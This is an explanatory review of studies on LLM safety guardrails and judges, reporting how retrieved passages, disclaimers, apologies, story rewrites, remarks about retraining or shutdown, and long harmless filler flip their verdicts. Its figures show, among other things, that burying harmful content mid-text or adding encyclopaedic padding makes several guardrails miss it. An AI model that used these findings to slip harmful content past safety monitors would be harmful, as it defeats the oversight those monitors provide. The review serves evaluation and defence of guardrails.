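In tests with one to ten retrieved passages, a single passage was enough to make the guardrails noticeably worse. When random passages replaced the related ones that had been retrieved, fewer verdicts flipped, but some still did. The paper concludes that even one harmless and irrelevant document weakens a guardrail.

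The test with random passages is the strictest in the study, because a passage about a football club or a river could not justify a new verdict. A related encyclopaedia entry might justify one by defining a slang word in the request or showing that a reply only repeats public knowledge.

The second retriever, Contriever, compares numerical representations of texts, so it can match a question to a passage that shares few words with it. Switching from BM25 to Contriever lowered the flip rates of most guardrails, but many flips remained, and the guardrails ranked in much the same order. The effect on the kind of flip was less consistent across guardrails. On harmless requests, for example, the switch reduced the share of negative flips for gpt-oss-20B but increased it for Llama Guard 4.

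The flip rate for replies also depended on which model had written them, but no model's replies were easier for every guardrail to judge. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 had their lowest flip rates on replies by Google's Gemma 7B, while gpt-oss-20B had its highest on the same replies.

In a further test, She and colleagues showed the guardrails five random passages each time and changed only the replies. For all five guardrails, verdicts flipped less often on replies that a model had written from random passages than on replies it had written from related ones. They suggest that replies written from random passages are more obviously safe or unsafe, which would leave fewer close cases.

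### Harmless requests

An addition that makes guardrails miss more harmful requests might also make them raise fewer false alarms. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,569 harmless requests from two collections, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard-1K. Both consist largely of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

About 14% of verdicts on these requests flipped when the guardrails' input also included five passages. Most of the flips corrected an error, changing a wrong verdict of unsafe to safe. However, the makers of the two collections chose these requests to provoke false alarms. Guardrails raise fewer false alarms on everyday questions, so the passages would correct fewer errors there.

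The two gpt-oss models made the fewest errors on harmful requests but raised the most false alarms on harmless ones. Llama Guard 4, the least stable guardrail on harmful requests, was the most stable on harmless ones. This doesn't necessarily mean it is robust. A lenient guardrail raises few false alarms to begin with, so context that pushes it towards "safe" can change few of its verdicts on harmless requests.

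### Does encyclopaedic text push verdicts towards "safe"?

She and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the neutral, encyclopaedic tone of the passages pushes verdicts towards "safe". The results for requests support this, as flips to "safe" outnumber flips to "unsafe" by about five to one on harmful requests and are also the majority on harmless ones. Misses rise and false alarms fall, which is compatible with a repairable drop in all scores, but the researchers can't confirm this because they recorded only the verdicts.

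Nobody had labelled the 54,179 replies as safe or unsafe, so the researchers drew 200 flips at random and labelled those replies by hand. For each guardrail, they took 30 replies to harmful requests and 10 to harmless ones. Of the flips, 107 went from unsafe to safe and 93 from safe to unsafe. In 200 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time, so the sample shows no clear tendency in either direction.

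The flips do show a loss of accuracy. Of the 200 flips, 127 were negative (right to wrong) and 73 were positive (wrong to right). If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in 10,000 trials. Only 107 flips went to "safe", so at least 20 of the negative flips were new false alarms. The other 93 went to "unsafe", so at least 34 of the negative flips were new misses. The passages made the guardrails worse at telling safe replies from unsafe ones, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

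The results for single guardrails vary a great deal:

| Negative flips among the labelled replies | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to harmful requests (30 each) | 17 | 10 | 24 | 22 | 23 |
| Replies to harmless requests (10 each) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

For Llama Guard 3, the passages corrected 20 of the 30 verdicts on replies to harmful requests. On replies to harmless requests, the three Llama Guards made a new error in 24 of 30 cases. Most replies to harmless requests are presumably harmless themselves, so the passages probably caused mostly false alarms by pushing verdicts towards "unsafe". For the two gpt-oss models, 13 of the 20 changed verdicts on replies to harmless requests were corrections.

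Guardrails clearly become more lenient when encyclopaedic passages are part of the message being judged. When the passages only accompany the message, verdicts become less accurate, some more lenient and others stricter, so the evidence does not support a general rule that encyclopaedic text makes guardrails lenient.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The researchers hand-labelled only 150 of the roughly 23,000 verdicts that the passages flipped on replies to harmful requests across the five guardrails. The 95% confidence interval for the 64% share of negative flips runs from about 56% to 72%. Intervals for single guardrails are much wider, such as 17% to 53% for Llama Guard 3. The researchers also took the same number of flips from each guardrail, although some guardrails flipped three times as often as others, so 64% is the average across guardrails and may not be the share among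 all flips.

The labels for requests have a different weakness, because they depend on the assumption that every request in the seven collections is unsafe under the 16 categories. If some are harmless or debatable, some of the negative flips among them were corrections.

She and colleagues did not report a noise floor. Alloula and colleagues, whose judges included Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-20B, found that outputs varied somewhat even at temperature 0. Noise can't explain the main result for requests, where flips to "safe" far outnumber flips to "unsafe", but it could account for much of the lowest flip rates, 3% for requests and 5% for replies. Noise may also have inflated the flip rate for replies in general, but it does not explain why negative flips outnumber positive ones.

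The passages always came with a template, made up of labels separating the documents from the question and an instruction to answer the question from the documents. The researchers did not test the template without documents, so it may have caused some of the flips. This matters most for the claim about a single document, where the template makes up a larger part of the added text. It does not affect the comparison between related and random passages, because both used the same template.

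### Later tests

*RAG-Safety-Bench* tests whether the answering models refuse harmful requests when documents are in the prompt, so it does not settle these questions. In the closest later test of guardrails, *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short safe and unsafe texts among Wikipedia passages and gave the combined texts to 15 guardrails, counting the strict and lenient settings of two models separately. They used no RAG template, and they discarded any Wikipedia passage that at least one of several screening guardrails marked unsafe.

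Their study is mainly about much longer inputs, but its shorter ones are comparable in size to those of She and colleagues. Going from 256 to 1,024 words adds 768 words, about as much as five passages. Four of the 15 guardrails show the range of results:

| | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 1,024 words | False positive rate, 256 words | False positive rate, 1,024 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
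| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron Guard V3 | 78.1% | 69.1% | 13.7% | 26.0% |

Unsafe recall fell for all 15 guardrails, by 12 points on average, and the false positive rate fell for 11 of them. Both Llama Guards became much more lenient, which agrees with the earlier results for requests and shows that the shift towards "safe" can occur without a RAG template. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a version of gpt-oss-20B trained for safety work, hardly changed.

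Nemotron Guard V3 missed more unsafe texts and also flagged more harmless ones, so it became worse at telling the two apart. Part of this decline may be due to formatting, because Chen and colleagues counted any answer without a readable verdict as an error.

The comparison isn't a replication, because even the 256-word inputs usually contain some Wikipedia text, so there is no condition without additions. The researchers also sampled the safe and unsafe texts separately for each length, so the table compares averages over different items and can't give a flip rate.

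Alloula and colleagues' shuffled explanations did little harm, but they were shorter than these passages and came after the conversation, outside the message being judged. Either difference could explain the milder result.

The two Wikipedia studies seem to disagree about whether related or random passages disturb guardrails more. In one, She and colleagues found that related passages do. In the other, Chen and colleagues found that random passages did more harm. Average unsafe recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points lower with random passages than with related ones, depending on input length. Only gpt-oss-safeguard-20B clearly showed the opposite pattern.

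Both findings can be true, because flips to "safe" and flips to "unsafe" offset each other in unsafe recall. Suppose related passages flip 8% of verdicts on harmful requests to "safe" and 5% to "unsafe", while random passages flip 7% to "safe" and 1% to "unsafe". The related passages flip more verdicts (13% versus 8%) but lower unsafe recall by only 3 points, compared with 6 for the random passages.

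## Do remarks that leave the judged content unchanged sway the verdict?

The guardrail studies used Wikipedia passages about other topics. Other harmless additions comment on the reply itself, such as a disclaimer at the start, or on the judging, such as a sentence about what the scores are for. Neither kind changes the content being judged, so neither should change the verdict.

### Disclaimers, moral warnings and other changes of tone

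The strictest test of remarks about a reply is the September 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, which left every reply unchanged. It used 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots. The study tested eight judges: a keyword filter, two guardrails and five set-ups of general chat models, two of which used GPT-4o-mini with different grading prompts.

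Five of the nine stock texts only changed the tone. Harmful replies received a disclaimer, a reflection on the ethics of the request, a block of mock reasoning about safety, or a closing moral warning. Refusals received a lecture on the dangers of the topic. The table shows each judge's flip rate on replies it first judged correctly, next to its noise floor.

| Judge | Disclaimer | Ethical reflection | Mock reasoning | Moral warning | Lecture | Noise floor |
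|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.7% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Taken together, these remarks flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. The rate was at most 0.6% for every other language-model judge, including GPT-4o-mini with its second prompt, which had the same 0.5% noise floor as the first. None of the nine texts had an effect on gpt-oss-safeguard-20B above its noise floor. DeepSeek's noise floor is higher than all its flip rates, so the study can't show whether the remarks affected it.

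The ethical reflection had the largest effect. It changed 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on harmful replies from unsafe to safe and 5 from safe to unsafe, lowering unsafe recall from 97% to 94%. It also made the judge less consistent, as verdicts on 3.3% of replies differed across repeated runs with the remark. Most of the flips were still systematic, since 3.1% of the correct verdicts flipped in all three runs.

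Quite a few verdicts also changed from wrong to right, which these flip rates don't count. The moral warning made Llama Guard 4 catch 16 of the 23 harmful replies it had missed, without losing any it had caught. The disclaimer and the mock reasoning each made Claude catch ten more harmful replies, again with no losses. The lecture corrected nine of Qwen's false alarms on refusals. Only these four tone-only effects, all improvements, remained significant after the Holm correction. Zhou and colleagues describe the tone-only effects that made verdicts worse as suggestive.

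However, the improvements may not all be faults. A closing warning that the information above is dangerous gives the judge a hint about what the reply contains, so it may not count as irrelevant context, which must carry no evidence about the verdict.

Additions that asserted something new moved some judges far more than remarks that did not. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) also tested both kinds of addition, using judges that could run code or query databases to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. Notes that asserted a false verdict overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts across four judges. The study concerns task success, not safety, but it suggests that a remark's content matters more than its presence.

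### Remarks about the judging

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) used one sentence to tell judges that models they scored low would be retrained, another that those models would be shut down, and a third that models they scored high would be released to millions of users. Three judges each assessed 1,520 replies with each sentence and with none, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

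The replies ranged from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. Verdicts shifted most on the borderline replies, which a language model had written to be subtly harmful. The table shows the share of these borderline replies that each judge marked unsafe, for requests from the safety benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuard.

| Judge, benchmark | No sentence | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
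| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

The largest drop on these benchmarks was 9.8 percentage points, from 33.1% to 23.3%. It came from the sentence about high scores, which the researchers had expected to make judges stricter, although the paper's abstract links the drop to the warnings about low scores. The largest drop after a warning about low scores was 7.1 points.

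In Gupta and colleagues' results, remarks that leave the judged content unchanged made judges more lenient fairly consistently on HarmBench, but not on WildGuard. On HarmBench, verdicts moved towards "safe" in 30 of the 36 combinations of judge, sentence and type of reply, and towards "unsafe" in 3. On WildGuard, they moved towards "safe" in 16 and towards "unsafe" in 13, and only DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient with any regularity. The paper nonetheless concludes that judges become consistently more lenient. It reports average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the sentence, but averaging its detailed results for the two benchmarks gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

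The study also doesn't measure how much verdicts vary by chance. DeepSeek-R1-32B, the judge with the largest drop, ran at temperature 0.6, where some verdicts change randomly. Its drop was also the largest of 72 differences, so it is probably partly due to chance. However, chance alone is unlikely to explain the one-sided pattern on HarmBench. Some of the shift was an improvement, because the judges wrongly flagged fewer harmless HarmBench replies.

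DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before the verdict. A keyword search of its reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences, and the researchers infer that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. However, a keyword search can miss paraphrases. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear occasionally in thousands of texts about harmful requests, so a count of exactly zero may mean that the search did not work properly.

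Remarks about the judging can also make verdicts stricter. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) added version numbers and notes from a review committee to the safety policy that judges of AI agents had to apply. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 10.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. Between identical runs, these two judges changed 1.1% and 6.8% of their verdicts, so noise could explain much of the difference between them. But most flips went from safe to unsafe, which noise would not cause. Weng and colleagues suggest that the official-looking details made the policy seem stricter.

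Rewording the judge's instructions can matter more than adding a remark to them. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve grading prompts with the same definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, it marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of one model's replies as harmful. Prompts that differed only in phrasing gave rates up to 20.1 points apart. Copyright cases produced most of the variation, and no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Nobody had labelled the replies, so the study doesn't show which prompt gave the best verdicts.

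### Apologies, wordiness and storytelling

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two replies was safer, with a tie as a third option. In one test, the replies were identical except that one began with the kind of apology chatbots use when they refuse, so the right answer was always a tie. The study scored each judge by the share of comparisons the apologetic version won minus the share it lost. The score was +97% for GPT-4 Turbo and between +39% and +83% for eight other judges. Cohere's Command R preferred the version without the apology (−49%), while the larger Command R Plus almost always chose a tie (−2%).

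In a more realistic test, the two replies came from different models, and the researchers added the apology to every reply from one model. That model's win rate rose by up to 15 points, depending on the judge. It rose by one point with Command R Plus and Mistral Large, and fell by 8 with Command R. Win rates differed by less than one point between identical runs, so noise does not explain the larger shifts. However, the apology changes more than the tone, because it also implies that the chatbot is refusing.

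Wordiness had less effect. When a language model lengthened one copy of a reply by rephrasing it, most judges slightly preferred the shorter copy or showed little preference. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preference, at −25%. When the replies came from different models, extra wordiness changed win rates by at most 2 points. This contradicts the common belief that judges favour long answers, at least where the longer answer adds no information.

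A change of style can affect yes/no verdicts too. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. Stories had the largest effect on four openly available judges:

| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, story |
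|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Rewriting replies as stories made three judges more lenient and Llama Guard 3 slightly stricter, while rewriting them as bullet points made all four slightly more accurate. Across 50 harmful replies, the 0.24 rise in the miss rate of HarmBench's judge is a net 12 extra misses. WildGuard's rise is a net five, which is not significant under the exact McNemar test. Unlike the stock remarks, the rewriting changed every sentence. A story may still count as harmful but give its harmful details less plainly, so these figures are weaker evidence about irrelevant additions than the results for replies left intact.

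### Why comparisons give much larger figures

The same small shift in a judge's scores can produce both a 97% preference and a 2% flip rate. Suppose a judge gives 100 harmful replies harmfulness scores between 0.60 and 0.95, and adding a disclaimer lowers every score by 0.02. With a decision threshold of 0.5, no verdict changes. But if the judge instead compares each reply with a copy that carries the disclaimer, the copy wins all 100 comparisons because its score is always lower. A small shift flips a yes/no verdict only if the score was already close to the threshold, but it can decide any comparison between two otherwise identical replies.

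Judges could avoid this by declaring a tie, but they often don't. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four judges pairs of replies that followed the formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. When asked to choose between the two replies, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases. When they scored each reply separately from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

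In a second experiment, the researchers made the less preferred reply in each pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of preferences when judges compared the replies directly, but only 9% when they scored each reply separately. The study concerns general quality, but the reasoning applies equally to safety. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had found that comparing two texts side by side draws judges towards superficial features.

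The same reasoning explains why the effect of the apology shrinks from 97% to 15 points when the replies come from different models. One reply is then often clearly safer, so a small influence can't change the verdict. It also helps explain why the yes/no studies differ. GPT-4o-mini caught 291 of the 300 harmful JailbreakBench replies, which suggests that few were close cases, whereas many of Gupta and colleagues' borderline replies were.

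The yes/no figures are therefore the relevant ones for guardrails and monitors, while the larger figures matter to researchers who use a judge to decide which of two models is safer.

### Particular judges or judges in general?

The same remark doesn't push most judges in the same direction, which suggests that they don't share a common weakness. A disclaimer made GPT-4o-mini miss some harmful replies and made Claude Haiku 4.5 catch more. Command R and Command R Plus reacted quite differently to the apology, even though they come from the same company. When Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, the judges mostly flipped their verdicts on different items. For any two judges, both flipped on fewer than 20% of the items where at least one did.

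A judge that is robust to one kind of addition is not necessarily robust to another. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more harmful replies when they were written as stories, but its unsafe recall fell sharply when they were placed among Wikipedia passages. Llama Guard 4 was vulnerable to both remarks and passages. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B was the most consistent, and its verdicts hardly changed with either.

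The evidence therefore supports claims about particular judges and remarks, but not the general claim that tone sways safety judges. The apology comes closest to a general effect. Nine of 11 judges favoured it, but they date from 2023 and 2024 and were making comparisons. For purely tonal remarks and yes/no verdicts, the harmful effects are small and limited mainly to GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4. Zhou and colleagues tested no frontier model as a judge. Weng and colleagues tested one, GPT-5.6-sol, and rewording the policy flipped no more of its verdicts than repeating the same input did.

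## How do the length of the text and the place of the harmful part matter?

Guardrails also screen long texts, such as reports, chat histories and the reasoning that some models write before they answer. One harmful paragraph makes a document unsafe, however much harmless text surrounds it. Researchers use a needle test to check whether a guardrail still catches that paragraph. They insert a needle, a short passage that decides the correct verdict, into a long harmless text, then vary the text's length and the needle's position.

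Early needle tests measured question answering. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models 10 to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was usually highest when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes did worse than with no documents at all.

### How the LongGuard benchmark works

*LongGuard*, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, applies the needle test to guardrails. The needles are requests and chatbot replies from 17 public safety benchmarks that label them safe or unsafe. Their average length varies by benchmark, from 8 to 182 words for requests and from 60 to 272 words for replies.

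The harmless text around the needles, called filler, comes from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles. The researchers screened it for unsafe passages using several of the guardrails they later tested, so those guardrails had already marked every passage safe. Ordinary documents would contain some passages that look suspicious, so the filler may push verdicts towards "safe" more strongly than ordinary text would.

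The texts have eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768 words, or roughly 44,000 tokens. The needle is at the beginning, a quarter of the way in, in the middle, three quarters of the way in, or at the end. At each length, 1,100 unsafe and 800 safe needles each appear once among random passages and once among passages on a similar topic, for a total of 30,400 texts. This total implies that each needle appears at only one of the five positions.

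A 100-word needle makes up 39% of the shortest text but only 0.3% of the longest. This drop in the needle's share of the input is called dilution.

The 15 guardrail set-ups include two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, each with a strict and a lenient setting. Qwen3Guard can also output "controversial", which the strict setting counts as unsafe and the lenient setting counts as safe.

### Longer texts, more misses

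Mean unsafe recall fell by 50 points between the shortest and the longest texts. The table shows the mean and six of the set-ups. The last column shows how often the researchers could not read a verdict from the answer at the longest length.

| Unsafe recall | 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 set-ups | 73.1% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 6.0% |
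| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 39.7% |

Mean unsafe recall fell at a fairly even rate, dropping by 12 to 17 points each time the text became four times as long, up to 16,384 words. Individual guardrails varied widely. WildGuard went from catching most unsafe texts to almost none, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20B lost only 15 points over the whole range.

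Good results on short texts do not guarantee good results on long ones. WildGuard started with higher unsafe recall than gpt-oss-safeguard-20B. Qwen3Guard-Gen's strict setting lost only 3 points between 256 and 1,024 words, but it lost another 51 by 32,768 words. It would have looked robust in a test that stopped at 1,000 words.

The researchers tried other fillers on six of the guardrails. Between the shortest and longest texts, mean unsafe recall fell from 69% to 27% with real chatbot conversations, from 84% to 49% with program code, and from 72% to 39% with the Chinese Wikipedia. Each figure is based on only about 50 unsafe needles, so the differences between fillers are uncertain, but the decline is clearly not limited to English encyclopaedia articles.

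The share of safe texts that guardrails marked safe barely changed on average, rising from 86.7% to 88.0%, although the paper's text gives the change as a fall of 1.3 points. This average combines two opposite trends, which appear when unreadable answers are separated from real verdicts.

### Real misses, unreadable answers and full context windows

Some guardrails stopped giving usable answers when the text was very long. Chen and colleagues counted these answers as errors, so each was a miss if the text was unsafe and a false alarm if it was safe. An operator's software can detect an unusable answer and try again or alert a person, whereas a wrong verdict of "safe" gives no sign that anything went wrong.

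At 32,768 words, four guardrails gave unreadable answers to more than 6% of texts: WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and two of Nvidia's Nemotron guardrails. Only these four also marked fewer safe texts as safe than they did at 256 words. If WildGuard's unreadable answers were spread evenly over safe and unsafe texts, it gave no usable verdict on about 40% of the unsafe texts and wrongly marked about 60% as safe. Under the same assumption, unreadable answers account for up to 6.5 of the 14.8 points that gpt-oss-safeguard-20B lost.

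In the other 11 set-ups, at most 0.3% of answers were unreadable. Mean unsafe recall still fell from 71% to 21% as the texts got longer, so formatting problems do not explain the overall result. The mean false positive rate also fell, from 13% to 5%, so these guardrails became much more lenient.

Lowering Qwen3Guard-Gen's decision threshold recovers only part of the recall it loses on long texts, and the model also becomes worse at telling unsafe texts from safe ones as texts get longer. Its lenient and strict settings allow a rough check of this, because they work like two thresholds for the same model. At 32,768 words, switching from lenient to strict raises unsafe recall from 10.3% to 33.5%, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. At 256 words, even the lenient setting has a higher recall (56.5%) and a lower false positive rate (3.6%).

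Some of the texts may also have been too long for the models. Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, whose context window holds 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. This could explain why ShieldGemma marked every text of 16,384 words or more as safe. But ShieldGemma's unsafe recall had already fallen from 41.5% to 6.7% at 4,096 words, when the text still fitted into the window. The average unsafe recall had also lost 29 of its 50 points by that length.

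A guardrail trained on long texts may do better. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that the software company ServiceNow trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The researchers tested it on 282 long texts, such as incident reports and conversations, after inserting harmful or manipulative passages into about half of them. Without written reasoning, it caught 96% of the safety risks and raised false alarms on 1% of the texts that contained none. When it reasoned in writing first, it caught only 78%.

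These results suggest that a collapse on long texts is avoidable. But the company built both the guardrail and the test. It also did not test the same harmful passages in short texts, so the results don't show how much recall the guardrail lost because of length.

### Length or dilution?

Adding filler makes a text longer and reduces the needle's share of it. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of 8,800 texts by repeating each unsafe needle until it filled the whole length. A 100-word needle appears about 330 times in the longest of these texts. Because they contain no harmless filler, the unsafe share stays the same as the texts get longer.

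| Mean unsafe recall | 256 words | 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Needle repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

The averages in the first row are slightly higher than those given earlier because this comparison leaves out Qwen3Guard's lenient settings.

The comparison shows that most of the misses do not come from an inability to process long texts, since the guardrails still flagged, on average, two thirds of the 32,768-word texts when everything in them was harmful. Dilution does not explain all of the misses either, because recall fell by 18 points even without any filler.

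The loss cannot be divided into 18 points caused by length and 33 caused by dilution, because no experiment can make a text longer while keeping both the amount of harmful text and its share of the words constant. Adding only filler lowers the share, and keeping the share constant requires more harmful text. In the repeated texts, each additional copy gives the guardrail another chance to catch the harm, which may offset some of the damage that length does. The 18 points could therefore underestimate the effect of length.

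Experiments on other tasks make this more plausible. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the beginning of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text in between. A small Llama model could still copy the facts word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Performance often fell even when the researchers used blank spaces instead of text. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, although Gemini gained 6. Performance also fell when the researchers prevented models from reading the filler, so a long input can lower performance even without competing content. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the tasks involved judging safety.

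A guardrail might also flag the repeated texts just for being repetitive, since a message that contains the same paragraph 330 times looks like spam or an attack. The researchers repeated only unsafe needles, so a guardrail that marked every repetitive text unsafe would get a perfect score in this test. They could have checked for this by repeating safe needles as well.

Chen and colleagues also grouped the texts with filler by how much of the text the needle made up. When it made up at least half, the guardrails caught 73.7% of unsafe requests and 83.5% of unsafe replies. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. Dilution would explain this drop, but the smallest shares occur only in long texts, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of dilution and length either.

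A better test is to change the length of the relevant passage instead of the length of the whole text. *Lost in the Haystack* (2025) did this for question answering, with seven models and questions on general knowledge, biomedicine and mathematics. When the relevant passage was shorter, accuracy dropped sharply and depended more on where the passage was. Total length therefore doesn't fully explain why short passages are hard to find, which supports the view that dilution matters. Chen and colleagues' measurements of attention inside six guardrails also support this view.

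### When many sentences are harmful

Each text in *LongGuard* contains a single needle, but a forum thread may contain many harmful posts. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave language models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from three collections of social media posts and online comments, one each for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity. Lists ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and up to 30,000 for two of the models. The researchers built 128 lists for each combination of conditions.

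The three models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, are general chat models from 2024. They are small and far behind current models, so the results are more useful for judging the direction of the effects than their magnitude.

In one experiment, researchers added harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones the same. All three models then found fewer of the harmful sentences, so dilution also occurs when the task is to point out the harm rather than judge the whole text. Recall also fell as the lists became longer.

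In another experiment, the length stayed the same while the share of harmful sentences rose from 5% to 50%. Both recall and precision (the share of alarms that are justified) increased. Precision rose partly because it increases with the share of harmful sentences even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, if a judge catches 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, 30% of its alarms are justified when 5% of the sentences are harmful, and 89% are justified when half are. Recall does not automatically increase in this way, so its rise is better evidence that harmful sentences are easier to detect when there are more of them.

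According to the paper's abstract, performance peaks when a quarter of the text is harmful and declines when harmful content dominates. Performance here is an average over harmful and harmless sentences. When half of the sentences were harmful, the models found more of the harmful ones but also mistakenly flagged more of the harmless ones.

The models were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at identifying them. When Llama 3 judged comments one at a time, it flagged 98% of the toxic ones, but it also flagged 37% of all comments when only 11% were toxic. In the lists, it flagged close to the right number of sentences, but often the wrong ones. A long text can therefore make a judge look well calibrated while it misses more of the harm.

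All three models found explicit harm, such as open insults, more easily than implicit harm, which the reader has to infer. The difference appears even when the models judge single sentences. In a sample with equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive sentences, Qwen2.5 caught 87% of the explicitly offensive ones and 59% of the implicitly offensive ones. The researchers compared the two types in lists of only one length, 1,500 tokens, so there is no evidence that additional text hides implicit harm more than explicit harm.

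### Beginning, middle or end?

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested the effect of position with 1,500-token lists of sentences, a quarter of them harmful. They put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third. The models usually found the largest share when the harmful sentences were in the first third and the smallest when they were in the last. The exception was Mistral, which did slightly better on toxic and offensive sentences in the middle third than in the first.

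*LongGuard* shows a different pattern. Averaged over the guardrails, unsafe recall was higher when the needle was at the very beginning or very end than when it was at one of the three positions in between. Chen and colleagues measure this as:

Edge advantage = mean recall at the two ends − mean recall at the three middle positions

The edge advantage grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words for requests, and from almost nothing to 18 points for replies. The guardrails caught the most unsafe replies when the needle was at the beginning, and they caught no more at the very end than in the middle. Each position has different needles, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the larger differences are too big to be explained that way.

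When the harmful part was at the end of a request, unsafe recall fell from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768, so that position lost much of its advantage. This change is hard to interpret because many answers were unreadable at the longer length. Software that cuts off text beyond the context window would have the same effect, because it would remove the harmful part.

Individual judges again differed widely from the average. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the edge advantage was 44 points for Nvidia's Nemotron reasoning guardrail and 38 for GuardReasoner, but position mattered little for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and PolyGuard. WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly all the harmful content, regardless of its position.

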